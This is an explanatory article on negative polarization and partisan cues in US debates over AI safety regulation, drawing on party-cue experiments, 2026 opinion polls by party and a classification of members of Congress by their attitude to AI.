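# Negative polarization of AI safety debates and the incentives to politicize risk mitigation

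## What negative polarization means

Negative polarization occurs when people move away from a political position because a group they dislike holds it. For example, a voter who would have accepted a rule turns against it after learning that the other party wants it. Political scientists have found this pattern in American opinion on welfare, immigration and trade. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because Congress and the states are deciding how far to regulate AI companies while many voters don't yet know where their party stands. If one party came to see AI safety as the other party's cause, rules that most voters in both parties would accept could lack the votes to pass.

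### Severe AI risk and who disputes it

The debate centers on severe risks, meaning harms from AI large enough to kill many people, disable essential services or take power out of human hands. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by Engagious, a firm that tests political messages on voters, divides these risks into three common categories. People may use AI to do catastrophic harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. People may use it to gain control over others. AI systems may themselves become a threat if they act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop them. Safety advocates are the people and groups who press for measures against these risks.

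Risk mitigation means rules or practices that lower the chance of serious harm. Engagious put six proposals to voters. They included having the Department of Energy test AI systems for dangers, requiring companies to report worrying incidents and keep an off switch for a crisis, and tightening export controls on AI chips. Another would let states pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing, which runs against preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In its first round of research, Engagious found that respondents backed the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

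People can oppose AI safety measures without disliking a political party. Some doubt that AI is dangerous, while others object to the proposed remedies. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who regards the spread of AI as a moral obligation and "far from a risk that we should fear". It also quotes David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI and wants to cut red tape so that American companies win. Both men belong to the tech right, the investors, founders and officials allied with the Republican Party who favour fast AI development and light regulation. Others in the industry warn that rules could slow development and put the country at a disadvantage to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. Someone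 can hold that view and still take severe risks seriously. Other sceptics, many of them academics on the left, think talk of catastrophe is speculative and distracts from harms that AI already causes.

### A reaction in a person, a tactic used on others

Negative polarization, as a reaction, occurs when a voter or legislator who dislikes a group learns that the group supports a measure and thinks less of the measure for that reason. When the group is a party, information about its position is called a party cue, and people without time to study the proposal can use it to form an opinion. Cues can also increase support, as when a Democrat warms to a rule because Democratic leaders endorse it. Republicans often turn against the rule in the same week, so the resulting split looks like a single reaction even though it has two causes.

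As a tactic, negative polarization means deliberately provoking that reaction in others. Someone who wants to stop a testing rule might tell Republican audiences that Democratic donors are behind it, without mentioning what the tests would cost or what problems they would find. They could spread the message through speeches, podcasts or a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The tactic fails if the audience's support for the rule outweighs its dislike of the donors.

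A Democratic senator or a safety advocate who sincerely praises a rule may turn Republicans against it without meaning to, so evidence that voters recoil from a cue doesn't show that anyone planned the reaction. Either side of the AI dispute can also provoke this reaction deliberately. Safety advocates could respond to an opponent's partisan attack by tying their own cause to the rival party and attacking the opponent's party.

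### Neighbouring ideas

Politicization is the broader term and means making a question a matter of political contest, whether or not the contest follows party lines. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested political statements about AI and automation that named no party. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, randomly assigning them to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement, or none. The pessimistic statement, which promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. Opinions still converged, as people moved more when they read a statement that opposed their initial outlook on the technology. This shows that political argument about AI can occur without driving people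 apart, but the statements dealt with jobs and the economy, so the result may not carry over to catastrophic risk, and the effect of adding a party label is unknown. Politicization also differs from salience, which is how much attention an issue gets and how much it weighs with voters. In the same experiment, the optimistic and balanced statements lowered people's willingness to sign a petition by about three points.

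Partisan sorting can open a gap between the parties without anyone changing their mind about a policy. Suppose 30 of 50 Republicans and 30 of 50 Democrats support a rule. If ten Republicans who support it become Democrats, and ten Democrats who oppose it become Republicans, support falls to 40% among Republicans and rises to 80% among Democrats, although the same 60 people support the rule. Polls taken before and after would appear to show dramatic polarization.

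Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Negative cues work through dislike of the other party, but people's feelings about each other can change without changing their opinions on policy. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that spoke as a member of one party or the other. People whose chatbot came from the opposing party and agreed with them ended with a warmth gap 5.3 points smaller than people who had an agreeable chatbot from their own party. The gap averaged 47.5 points before the conversation. Their positions on the issue did not shift, and the change in warmth had disappeared when Kim and colleagues surveyed the same people again at least four weeks later.

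Negative partisanship concerns how people vote and which party they are loyal to. In 2016 the political scientists Alan Abramowitz and Steven Webster described a growing number of Americans whose politics rest more on dislike of the opposing party than on fondness for their own. Over several decades, feelings towards the other party had grown much colder and feelings towards one's own had not grown warmer, yet party loyalty in voting had risen. Such voters are likely candidates for negative polarization on AI, but they won't necessarily polarize on it. Someone may vote Republican in every election to keep Democrats out and still think that a Democratic bill on testing AI models is sensible.

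People can also disagree about AI simply because they differ over values or evidence. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) summarizes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada, in which Sophie Borwein and colleagues sorted people by what they expected AI to do to prices, product quality and jobs. Those who saw a threat wanted policies to delay or stop job losses, while those who saw a benefit preferred helping workers adapt. These beliefs lined up with party preference, but people might have differed in this way even if no politician had ever mentioned AI. A difference between the parties may also come from something other than party affiliation. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, found strict AI regulation more popular among Democrats than Republicans, but party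 had no significant effect once they controlled for respondents' other characteristics.

Polarization can occur among politicians and party figures (elite polarization) and among ordinary voters (mass polarization). Voters take cues from party figures, so the parties in Congress may split over an AI rule well before their voters do.

### Two measures and a worked example

The *party gap* is the difference in average support for a measure between the two parties' voters. Any poll that records respondents' party can measure it. The *negative-cue effect* is the change in support for a measure among one party's voters when they hear that the other party endorses it. Researchers estimate this effect by describing the same measure to two randomly chosen groups and mentioning the endorsement to only one.

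The figures below are invented and assume a public split evenly between the parties. The top row shows support for an AI rule with no cue, and the next row shows support after a Democratic leader endorses it. The other rows show two ways to reach the same party gap.

| Case | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap (points) | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 60% | 62% | 2 | 61% |
| Democratic leader endorses | 48% | 70% | 22 | 59% |
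| Only Democrats respond | 60% | 82% | 22 | 71% |
| Only Republicans respond | 40% | 62% | 22 | 51% |

In the main example, the negative-cue effect among Republicans is 48 − 60 = −12 points, and Democrats move by 70 − 62 = +8 points. If *N* is the Republican change and *P* is the Democratic change, the party gap widens by *P* − *N*, here 8 + 12 = 20 points, while support in the whole public changes by (*P* + *N*)/2, here −2 points. Because opposite movements add up in the gap but offset each other in the average, a rule can become sharply partisan while its overall support hardly changes.

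Among Republicans a majority has become a minority, even though overall support has fallen only from 61% to 59%, a change small enough to look like noise. The shift matters to Republican legislators, who must first win a Republican primary. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach a final vote, which usually requires votes from both parties. The starting point is plausible, since researchers at the University of Maryland found that 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

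The party gap by itself is weak evidence of negative polarization. In the table, the gap is 22 points whether the negative-cue effect is −12, zero or −20. The gap can also widen while both parties' voters move the same way. According to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, a 2026 poll showed support for AI data centres falling among all Americans, with hostility growing faster among Democrats. Republicans were moving towards the Democratic position more slowly, rather than recoiling from it.

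The negative-cue effect is a closer measure, but it also has problems. If people in the no-cue group already know which party is behind the rule, the experiment understates the effect. Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. With 500 Republicans in each group, a measured drop of 12 points has a margin of error of about six points either way. An endorsement also conveys information as well as arousing dislike, so dislike may not account for the whole drop.

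### Cohen and Nicholson on party cues

*Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) is the best-known demonstration that a party's position can outweigh a policy's content. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong views and gave them what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare plan. One version of the plan offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. The other paid $250 a month and cut families off for life after 18 months. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans backed the plan, and the other half read the reverse.

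Students rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Liberals gave it an average of 5.46 if Democrats backed it and 3.15 if Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 without. Whether the plan was generous or harsh made no significant difference in either group. When asked what had shaped their view, the students rated the details of the proposal at 5.71 on a seven-point scale and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican at 3.25. If people are this unaware of their party's influence, asking voters in a poll why they oppose an AI rule will not reveal it.

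Cohen then added groups that received no party information, which makes it possible to measure the effect of party cues. In one study, 54 liberal students each read one plan, and in another, 31 conservative students read both plans side by side.

| Students and plan | No cue | With cue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, generous plan, Republicans in favour | 4.75 | 3.20 | −1.55 |
| Liberals, harsh plan, Democrats in favour | 3.31 | 5.00 | +1.69 |
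| Conservatives, harsh plan, Democrats in favour | 4.71 | 3.57 | −1.14 |
| Conservatives, generous plan, Republicans in favour | 3.00 | 5.00 | +2.00 |

Without a party cue, the students preferred the plan that fitted their ideology. The cue reversed the preference in both groups. But the drops in ratings can't be attributed to the opposing party's position alone, because students learned where both parties stood. A liberal who rated the generous plan lower may have been reacting against the Republicans or following the Democrats. A small follow-up supports the second explanation. In it, 29 liberals rated the generous plan 5.20 with no cue and 4.07 when Cohen told them only that Democrats opposed it.

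In *Polarizing Cues* (2012), the political scientist Stephen Nicholson separated an endorsement's effect on the politician's own party from its effect on the other party. During the 2008 presidential campaign, he asked people about immigration reform and help with housing foreclosures, on which Barack Obama and John McCain took the same positions. A control group read only the policy, while other groups read the same words and were told that Obama or McCain supported it. McCain's endorsement did not raise support among Republicans, nor Obama's among Democrats, but each made members of the other party more likely to oppose the policy. In a further test, President Bush's endorsement also left Republicans unmoved and turned Democrats against the policy. Nicholson also compared leaders' names with party labels and concluded that people were reacting against the politicians rather than the parties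 as such.

The two bodies of work differ on which force is stronger. Differences in the cues may explain part of this. Cohen's students read that nearly a whole party in the House backed a plan, with quotations from both sides, while Nicholson's respondents read one famous name. Cohen's students also came from a narrow pool of committed partisans. In both sets of experiments, opinion moved while the text of the policy stayed fixed. More recently, Ma and Miles (2025) randomized the parties' stances on a hypothetical trade agreement and found that negative cues significantly reduced support. They count both opposition from one's own party and support from the other party as negative cues, which is a wider definition than the one in the worked example.

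Cohen expected party influence to be greatest where a policy is ambiguous and the party is relevant to the issue. Rules on AI are fairly ambiguous. Few voters have a settled picture of "safety testing", which may call to mind a crash test for cars or a bureaucrat with a veto. Clearer information might weaken the effect. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study in which the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague found that people who received clear policy information were less likely to let partisan cues determine their opinions. Encouraging people to think harder about politics did not measurably help.

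### No direct test on an AI rule

As of early December 2026, no known experiment had randomly varied which party endorsed an AI rule and then measured support for it. Unpublished ones may well exist, since campaigns and advocacy groups commission such tests privately. The size of the negative-cue effect on support for AI regulation is still unknown, and estimates from studies of welfare or trade policy are a rough guide to it.

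Several studies come close to testing whether a politician's or party's backing changes support for an AI safety rule. According to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, a POLITICO poll of more than 2,000 people found that views of data centres swung noticeably when the centres were associated with President Trump. The poll linked a leader to AI building projects rather than to a safety rule. Toscano and Stone randomized a congressional candidate's party and stance, such as making AI companies liable for harms to children. They measured willingness to vote for the candidate, but not whether the candidate's backing changed support for the policy. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment in which people read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic or Republican candidates. The measured outcomes included views on AI regulation and on a moratorium,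 but the experiment presented the candidates as misusing AI rather than proposing rules for it.

*National AI Toplines* (2025), a November 2025 poll of about 2,250 likely voters by the advocacy group Demand Progress, offers a more suggestive comparison. When asked about a bill to stop states from regulating AI, with no party named, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said that states should be allowed to make their own laws, a gap of 10 points. A later question named the parties, saying that Republicans wanted to add the ban to the annual military funding bill and Democrats objected. This time 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans sided with the states, a gap of 33 points. Republican support was 15 points lower and Democratic support 8 points higher, a pattern similar to the worked example. But the later question also mentioned military funding, national security and economic growth,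 and everyone answered the questions in the same order. Some Republicans may have responded to the security argument rather than to the name of their party.

A proper test would be inexpensive. Researchers would describe one rule in the same words to everyone, randomly attach a Democratic endorsement, a Republican one, both or neither, and compare each group with the one that saw no endorsement. To separate the effect of a leader's identity from that of the leader's arguments, they could borrow from *Is it the Message or the Messenger* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023), which did so for beliefs about immigration. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a trial registered in August, will not provide this test because it asks people to reflect on their economic or cultural identity and contains no party cue.

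### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a voter turns against a testing rule because its sponsor has lied about earlier bills. This is distrust of a source, and it may be sensible. It counts as negative polarization only if the voter reacts this way because of the sponsor's party. One test is to imagine an equally dishonest sponsor from the voter's own party. If the voter would distrust that sponsor just as much, party is irrelevant. In practice, people forgive their own side's lies more readily, and the two motives mix. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the person's party made it 28% less persuasive. The drop might reflect partisan dislike or ordinary caution about a source described as biased.

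Suppose a voter thinks there is a 60% chance that a rule is good. If the sponsor is so unreliable that it endorses good and bad rules equally often, the voter learns nothing from the endorsement and the estimate should stay at 60%. For the estimate to fall to 48%, the voter must believe that the sponsor endorses bad rules about 1.6 times as often as good ones. Distrust alone therefore justifies ignoring an endorsement, but moving against the rule requires some reason to think the sponsor's support is a bad sign. A voter can have such a reason when the parties' supporters have opposed interests, so that a gain for one side is a loss for the other. That reason is harder to find for a rule against engineered pandemics, which would kill Republicans and Democrats alike.

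A libertarian who opposes all regulation of business will oppose the rule with no cue, with a Democratic cue and with a Republican one, so the negative-cue effect is zero and the objection is one of principle. Many such libertarians in one party will still widen the party gap. They also make negative polarization harder for researchers to detect, because people already at the bottom of the support scale can't move lower in response to a cue. But people who oppose regulation in general don't always oppose it for AI. In the Demand Progress poll, 61% of Republicans worried more that government would regulate business too much than too little, yet 62% worried more that it would not regulate AI enough. Negative polarization is more likely in a self-described libertarian who objects to AI testing when a Democrat sponsors it but tolerates it when a Republican does.

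Negative polarization is hardest to identify when a party changes sides after the presidency changes hands. Imagine that a Republican takes office and endorses federal testing of AI models, and that over the next year Republican support rises by 15 points while Democratic support falls by 15. The Republican shift is people following their own leader. There is good evidence that they do this. In the experiment reported in *Does Party Trump Ideology*, many Republicans followed Donald Trump whether the position attributed to him was liberal or conservative. Only the Democratic shift could be negative polarization, and it has another possible explanation. The agency that runs the tests now answers to a president whom Democrats distrust, and they may fear that officials will go easy on friendly companies and hard on the rest. They would then be reacting to a possible change in how the rule is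 applied, even though its text is the same.

Researchers could separate fear of misuse from reaction to the president's name by describing a version of the rule in which a body outside the president's control does the testing. If Democratic support recovers, fear of misuse explains the fall. If it stays down, the president's name is the likelier cause. Legislators are a separate case because a senator may vote against a rule only to deny the president a success, without thinking any less of the rule. This strategic opposition becomes negative polarization when the senator's own view of the rule worsens, or when the senator's voters turn against the rule because of the vote.

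## How far AI risk divides voters and legislators

In autumn 2026, most Democratic and most Republican voters wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, but many of their representatives in Congress had taken opposite sides. Democratic voters were more worried than Republicans, though the size of the gap depended heavily on what pollsters asked. The parties divide to different degrees on concern about AI, support for regulating it, trust in the government to do so, and the positions of their elected officials, yet people often cite figures on one of these as evidence about another.

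### Concern about AI

In July 2023, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to believe that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Three in four voters in each party held this view in a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). From 2021, the Pew Research Center found Republicans more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By June 2025 that difference had gone, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew's text, reposted in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decisions, found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern in data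 from October 2025.

A partisan gap over AI opened in 2026. In March, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. In late September, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults and found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The sample included 1,066 Democrats and 669 Republicans, counting independents who lean towards a party (AP-NORC, 2026), so the 22-point gap has a margin of error of about six points.

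Other autumn polls also found more concern among Democrats than Republicans. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults in October. According to ABC's report, carried in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said AI was bad for society, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction.

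Much of the movement seems to have come from the left. The share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Only liberals appear to have responded, which counts against a simple story of Republicans recoiling from a Democratic cause. But if the warnings of 2026 would otherwise have alarmed people of every political leaning, something may have held conservatives back, possibly party cues.

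There is one hint that Republican concern about the pace of AI has actually fallen. In a survey that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's survey four months later, Republican agreement was 12 points lower and Democratic agreement 5 points higher. If YouGov's party samples were about as large as AP-NORC's, chance alone would rarely widen the gap between the parties from 5 points to 22. Between the two surveys, the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown and President Trump had rejected the idea. The timing is consistent with negative polarization, but also with Republicans following their own president. The change may also be due to method, since the two organizations worded the question differently. Only 1% of YouGov's respondents said that AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8%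 of AP-NORC's.

The parties differ least in the share of voters who hold the most pessimistic view of AI risk. In September, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for POLITICO how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the answers by 2024 presidential vote. On both the left and the right, 17% thought it almost certain, but 26% on the left saw a significant risk, compared with 17% on the right. Including those who saw a moderate risk, the totals were 72% on the left and 61% on the right.

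Many people who worry about AI risk don't treat AI as a voting issue. In a June 2026 survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Party cues may more easily change opinions that voters hold this lightly.

### Support for regulation

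The party gap on regulation ranges from almost nothing to more than 25 points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked in June and July whether government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Majorities in both parties said "too little", but the Democratic majority was much larger. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked in September whether people put safety or innovation first and found similar answers in both parties. The table compares these results with three others.

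| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety before innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Worry more that government will regulate AI too little | Demand Progress, November 2025 | 71% | 62% | 9 |
| Pause AI development (by 2024 vote) | POLITICO, in The Blaze, September 2026 | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
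| Federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | ABC, in The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 80% | 54% | 26 |

The two widest gaps come from questions about the government's record. Donald Trump was president in 2026, so Republicans who answered "too little" were criticizing a president of their own party, while Democrats had an extra reason to give that answer. The question about safety and innovation did not involve judging the president. Part of the 26-point gap therefore probably reflects views of Trump. The wording can't explain everything, because the Demand Progress question also concerned government regulation and its gap was only 9 points. That poll took place almost a year earlier, so the difference between the parties may also have grown since.

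The party gap in the Demand Progress poll was 40 points on regulating business in general, so in late 2025 voters were not yet treating AI as part of the parties' long-standing dispute over regulation.

The most popular measures must have many Republican supporters. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The release gives no party breakdown, but if a third of adults are Republicans, at least 58% of Republicans must support the standards for the total to reach 86%, even if everyone else supports them. The minimum is higher if Republicans are a larger share of adults or if anyone else opposes the standards. The same poll found 73% of adults concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More people worried about humans using AI to do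 harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%).

Voters also divide more over some purposes of AI policy than others. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with countries such as China, and Democrats to stress environmental harm. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans in a May Fox News poll ranked the public interest above innovation, but about six in ten in each party took opposite sides on coordinating with other countries. The wide gaps are over climate, China and international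 cooperation, on which the parties had taken sides long before AI became a political issue.

Data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, combine several of these concerns. In an AP poll described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. Yet about 60% of voters in each party wanted limits on new centres. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans objected to a centre in their own community. That 30-point gap is wider than any in the table, though majorities of both parties objected. People may oppose a nearby centre because of noise or electricity prices, so their opposition is weak evidence of support for testing AI models.

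### Trust in government and in the parties

Democrats want more AI regulation than Republicans do, but they have less faith in the government to carry it out. In a 2026 Pew study, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI, and more Democrats than Republicans were sceptical, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. CBS News similarly found that most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure proper use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

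This ordering may depend on who is president. In an early 2026 Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same share as in 2023, although the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The total could have stayed steady because Democrats lost confidence while Republicans gained it. If so, the gap could reverse under the next Democratic president.

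Trust in the parties on AI is low, and poll results differ widely depending on whether pollsters accept "neither" as an answer. In April Fox News (2026) asked which party would handle AI better, and 51% of voters chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. In September Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) counted "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, and the Democrats led by 42% to 29%. In the AP-NORC poll, taken the same month, 39% of adults trusted neither party, 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% preferred the Republicans. Only about half of the people who identified with a party thought their own side was better equipped to deal with AI.

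Polls without a "not sure" option can hide how many Republicans have no firm opinion of the president's AI policy. In the ABC poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, as did 49% of other Republicans. MAGA supporters make up about six in ten Republicans, so roughly two-thirds of the party approved. In *Trump and AI*, which offered a "not sure" option, 42% of Republicans chose it, 40% approved and 18% disapproved. Of those with an opinion, about two-thirds approved, as in the ABC poll. Many Republicans who appear to back the president on AI may not have thought about his policy before being polled.

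### Members of Congress

In 2026 Anusha Mathur of the news outlet NOTUS tried to classify every member of Congress by attitude to AI. Mathur found enough public statements and proposed bills to sort 256 members into three groups: generally positive about AI, generally critical, and mixed. Mathur classified nearly 70% of the Republicans as positive and fewer than 15% as critical, compared with fewer than 15% of the Democrats as positive and nearly 60% as critical.

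Mathur calls the method inherently subjective. Members who had sponsored a bill for stronger safeguards or made sceptical remarks usually counted as critical, while those who had argued for deregulation to advance AI usually counted as positive. These labels combine opinions of the technology, of regulation and of building projects. A senator who wants both mandatory safety tests and faster permits for power lines fits both labels. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but fears that a terrorist could misuse it might count as critical for sponsoring a testing bill. The database also doesn't separate severe risks from other concerns. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, spoke to Mathur about concentrated wealth, the cost of data centres and chatbots that say dangerous things to children.

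Mathur then emailed all the members to give them a chance to object, interviewed ten and received written statements from 38 more. The first version had listed about a dozen more Democrats as critical, but their communications staff protested that the word oversimplified their views, and Mathur moved them to the mixed group. Representative Dave Min of California, for example, had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if politicians failed to prepare for AI. His later statement praised innovation and also called for attention to safety and jobs, and Mathur changed Min's rating.

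A dozen members make up 9% of the 134 Democrats in the database, so before the changes the critical share of Democrats was just under 70%, about the same as the positive share of Republicans. Democrats look more moderate in the final figures partly because of how their offices wanted to appear. Only one Democrat rated as positive objected, and the only Republican office that asked for a change wanted to move from mixed to very positive. The requests suggest that in 2026 Republicans were more comfortable being known as supporters of AI than Democrats were being known as its critics.

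The database also leaves out more than half of Congress. Its percentages correspond to about 80 positive Republicans and 80 critical Democrats, while each party has more than 250 members across the two chambers. The omitted members, who had said nothing usable about AI, may hold weaker views or none. Votes on particular measures can also cut across the general pattern, and a legislator's general attitude to AI is a poor guide to their vote on a bill that names a specific harm. The Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, passed the House by 409 votes to 2. The Senate overwhelmingly rejected a proposal from House Republicans to block most state and local AI rules for ten years.

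### Local officials before the split

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, so the party gap fell from 32 points to 16.

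Officials from the two parties agreed more about what AI would do than about how to respond. They held similar views on most of its risks and benefits, including surveillance and misinformation, which most officials expected to increase. Democrats were more supportive of a long list of policies, including rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Many of the others, such as higher corporate taxes, stronger antitrust rules and wage subsidies, had divided the parties for decades, so much of the disagreement may have had little to do with AI.

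The halved gap shows that Republican politicians can become more favourable to regulation when the technology makes news, even under a Democratic president. It doesn't show that the split in Congress reversed that trend, because Hatz and colleagues surveyed no state or federal officials, ended their surveys in 2023, and asked about regulation in principle, which is easier to support than a bill. NOTUS's reporting does suggest that Congress itself changed. In 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats jointly backed 85 recommendations on AI, and members told Mathur that such cooperation had since largely stopped.

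### Whether the divide is peculiar to the United States

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked whether AI requires regulation, and support for regulation was strong in all seven countries. They then showed respondents pairs of invented proposals that differed in three ways: whether the aim was innovation or safety, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. These features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. On average, a proposal aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one aimed at innovation.

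Left-right ideology predicted neither support for regulation nor preferences among the proposals. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favoured safety more strongly. The result shows that a left-right divide over AI rules is not inevitable, but not that Americans are unusual. The published results on ideology pool all seven countries, and Americans made up 14% of the sample. A 20-point division found only in the United States would shrink to less than 3 points in the pooled figures, and an opposite pattern elsewhere could cancel it out.

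Ideology also differs from party. An American conservative may dislike the Republican leadership, and "left" means something different in China than in the United States. The timing also matters, because Pew had found the two American parties equally concerned only six months before the survey. Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents had one of the strongest preferences for safety over innovation, along with those in Britain and Germany. To find out whether the party gap of autumn 2026 is unique to the United States, researchers would have to repeat the survey and report the effect of party separately for each country.

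### Legislators compared with their voters

Polarization over AI is clearest among politicians. Republicans and Democrats in Congress who have taken a public position on AI mostly disagree along party lines about how much the government should do. Voters also differ by party, more in how concerned they are and how they rate the government's record than in whether to put safety first, but majorities of both parties usually agree. The gap between voters alone doesn't establish negative polarization.

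Republican legislators are much further from their voters on AI than Democratic legislators are from theirs. In the NOTUS database, Republican legislators who are positive about AI outnumber critical ones by more than four to one, while Republican voters in the ABC poll split almost evenly, with 51% calling AI good for society and 47% bad. Democratic legislators and voters roughly match, with nearly 60% of classified legislators critical and 63% of voters calling AI bad for society. The comparison is rough because legislators could be placed in a mixed category, while voters had to choose.

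There is little evidence that Republican voters are moving towards their legislators, as they should be if the legislators were ahead of them. Conservative worry about AI ending humanity hardly changed between 2023 and 2026. The share of Republicans who think AI is moving too fast appeared to fall over the summer, but that comparison relies on two different pollsters. MAGA Republicans are closer to the president's position, with 53% supporting new data centres nationally, compared with 30% of all Americans. They may have taken their view from Trump, or people who already liked the industry's plans may be more drawn to the movement. Democratic voters have moved further, but their legislators seem unlikely to have led them, because many of those legislators' offices resisted being called critical of AI.

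For now, Republican legislators are better described as apart from voters than ahead of them. Some of that distance may not be partisan. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than other people did, and most members of Congress fit that description.

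## How a new technology acquires party sides

In 2019 Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature voted unanimously to regulate a use of AI. Two years later Colorado's legislature regulated another use of AI on a strict party-line vote. This can happen without anyone wanting AI to unite or divide the parties. Legislators have no party position to follow on a new technology, so they look for something familiar in the bill, such as an old dispute or a lobby they usually trust. If they find it, they tend to take the side they took before. Other legislators, and later voters, can then use the split to infer their own party's position.

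In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied this process in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. They name four partisan triggers, features of a debate that can set off party loyalties: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which policy area the issue falls into.

### The triggers in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

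An Idaho bill dealt with software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Its supporters first warned that the software could discriminate by race, and the bill required proof that it did not. One legislator denied that such bias existed, and a defence lawyers' group called it theoretical. The Republican sponsor then changed the problem definition, which is the account of what has gone wrong and why the law should change. The new argument was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed the bias requirement, kept a rule opening the software's documents to the public, and passed the bill with no votes against. The parties had argued about racial bias for decades, but neither had a position on software whose workings were secret.

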